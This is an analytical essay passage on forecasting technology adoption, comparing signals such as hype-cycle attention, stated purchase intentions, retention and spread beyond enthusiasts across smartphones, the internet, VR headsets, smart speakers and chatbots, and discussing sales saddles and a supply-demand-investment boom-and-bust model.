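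Gartner put generative AI at the top of the peak in 2023 and at the edge of the trough in 2024, according to Campus Technology's *Cloud AI Services Slide Back to Rock Bottom in Gartner 'Hype Cycle'* (2024). ChatGPT's weekly users then rose from 200 million in August 2024 to 500 million in March 2025. The placement may have been right, since Gartner's vertical axis measures expectations, but anyone who read it as a forecast of use would have expected a decline. Headsets and smart speakers also attracted heavy attention early on, so attention did not separate the lasting products from the rest.

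### Stated intentions

Surveys of what people plan to buy are one of the few signals available before launch. Morwitz (2014) reviewed the research in *Consumers' Purchase Intentions and their Behavior* and concluded that intentions predict sales, but imperfectly. The surveys tend to overestimate sales, as Vartanova and colleagues also note.

Asking people what they plan to buy may also make their intentions look more reliable than they are. If people who state a plan are more likely to carry it out, a follow-up of survey respondents overstates how well stated intentions predict everyone else's purchases. Researchers writing for MarketingProfs tested for this by using demographic and behavioural data to estimate the intentions of survey respondents and of similar people who had not been surveyed. They then compared how closely the estimates matched what each group bought. From three field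 studies, one with customers of a French online grocer and the others on cars and personal computers, they concluded that intentions predict behaviour less well than earlier work had suggested.

How far to discount people's stated intentions varies between products, so a forecaster should record the intention and check it later. In February 2026, 49 percent of American adults used chatbots, and 21 percent of those who didn't thought they were at least somewhat likely to start within a year. If all of them did and nobody quit, use would reach about 60 percent in February 2027. If half of them did, it would reach 54 percent. An intention without a date is much harder to check. Most smart speaker owners said they would replace their speaker when necessary, and a fall in sales would not prove them wrong, because they may be keeping their speakers longer.

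### The signals side by side

The table shows what a forecaster could have known in roughly the first four years. A dash means no comparable figure is available from that period. Smartphones are dated from the iPhone and the internet from its opening to commercial traffic.

| Signal | Smartphones, 2007–2011 | Internet, 1995–1999 | VR headsets, 2016–2020 | Smart speakers, 2015–2019 | Chatbots, 2022–2026 |
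|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take-off | Yes | Yes | Yes, then a fall | Yes | Yes |
| Retention | – | – | – | Good | Partial figures, better than headsets |
| Frequent use | – | – | – | 69% of owners daily | A quarter to half of users daily |
| Growth without subsidy or bundling | No | Mostly | No | No | No, mostly free |
| Spread beyond enthusiasts | 35% of adults | About 36%, mostly younger and richer people | No, mainly gamers | 23% of people aged 12 and over | 49% of adults, 23% of those over 64 |
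| Infrastructure in place | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Heavy press attention | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stated intentions | – | – | – | 69% of owners would replace theirs | 21% of nonusers likely to start |
| Later outcome | 91% of adults | About 90% | Shipments peaked in 2021 | Level near 35%, then 39% in 2026 | Unknown |

Spread beyond enthusiasts comes closest to separating lasting growth from hype in the four cases whose outcomes are known. Smartphones and the internet had both passed 30 percent adoption, while smart speakers had reached only 23 percent. But there was no reason to choose 30 percent as the dividing line in advance, and smart speakers passed it two years later without going much further. Use after purchase is a better sign of whether a product will last, but the figures for headsets arrived too late to help. Attention, infrastructure and take-off appeared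 in products with very different outcomes.

### Five cases chosen with hindsight

With so few cases, a signal could easily appear to work by luck. If each of the eight signals were only a coin toss for each product, any one of them would have a 1 in 16 chance of sorting all four settled products correctly, and there would be about a 40 percent chance that at least one did.

Low use soon after launch can show that one version of a product has failed, but it doesn't reliably predict whether the category will last. 3D television and the Humane AI Pin both had low early use, and both disappeared. Fewer than a tenth of buyers of Meta's first camera glasses used them in a given month, yet the next version sold millions of pairs.

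A proper test would include every product launched in a given year, set the threshold for each signal beforehand and wait for the outcomes. The 2027 forecasts by Vartanova and colleagues partly meet this standard, but they cover ownership, not use. Until someone runs such a test, the signals in the table are hypotheses with a few supporting examples.

### Saddle or ceiling

A slowdown looks much the same whether a product is in a saddle (a temporary drop in sales) or has reached its ceiling. In the histories that Chandrasekaran and Tellis studied, average penetration was 31 percent when sales began to fall and 41 percent when they recovered about eight years later, a gain of little more than one percentage point a year. Smart speaker ownership in Edison's surveys rose at about the same pace, from 35 percent in 2022 to 39 percent in 2026. The speakers could be halfway through a typical saddle,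 although Pew's lower figure of 35 percent for 2026 would suggest a ceiling.

Recovery is also less likely for a new product than the published rates imply. Even after leaving out products that never took off, Chandrasekaran and Tellis estimated that 11 percent of the electronics histories would never regain their peak. For example, they suspect that the DVD player prevented the VCR from recovering in Portugal and Spain. Voice assistants on phones could do the same to smart speakers. A forecaster can look for such a substitute and check whether existing owners still use and replace the product, but the findings can only make recovery seem more or less likely.

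Chatbots have no unit sales, so a saddle would show up as fewer new users each year. The share of working-age Americans using generative AI grew by about 25 percentage points a year until August 2024 and by about 10 afterwards. That 60 percent drop in growth is twice as deep as the average saddle, which fits the finding that products with bigger take-offs have bigger falls. Total use kept rising. A two-year fall in the number of current users would be a much worse sign, and the small dip in August 2026 is too recent to count as one.

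### A model with repeated booms and busts

Some models produce booms and busts even when demand is real. Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, describe a product by its supply x, demand y and investment z:

dx/dt = bz − dx

dy/dt = ry(1 − y/u) − αxy

dz/dt = αxy − cz

Investment creates supply, which wears out at rate d. Demand grows along a logistic curve towards a ceiling u, but supply reduces it by satisfying customers. Sales attract new investment, which fades at rate c. The coefficient α sets how strongly sales satisfy demand and attract investment. With Roman and Bertolotti's values and a ceiling of 100, demand settles at 50 when α is 0.002. Above about 0.005, demand never settles, because investors keep building for demand that the last round of supply has already met.

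When ten technologies are linked in a network, demand for one raises the ceiling of its neighbours at a rate σ. With α at only 0.001, the network settles when σ is 0.001 but goes through irregular booms and busts when σ is 0.005. Tiny differences in starting demand lead to quite different paths. Each boom is generally larger than the last, and demand eventually collapses to zero, so in this model record demand is no evidence against a coming bust.

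Roman and Bertolotti picked the values to illustrate the behaviour and did not estimate them from any real market. They compare the busts mainly with 6.1 million sales of NFTs, tradable digital certificates of ownership, because the patterns are similar. They do not claim that a bust in AI is inevitable. The assumption that supply uses up demand suits a car or a games console better than a chatbot, because one answer from a chatbot often leads to another question.

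Growth figures can't rule out such a model, but its busts come from investment running ahead of demand, so one signal to watch is whether people keep using a product after companies cut promotion, free allowances or spending. If they do, its use does not depend on the boom. The number of headsets in use fell in 2024 even though Meta was still losing billions of dollars on them. We don't yet know whether chatbots would keep their users after such cuts, because companies still give most users free access.
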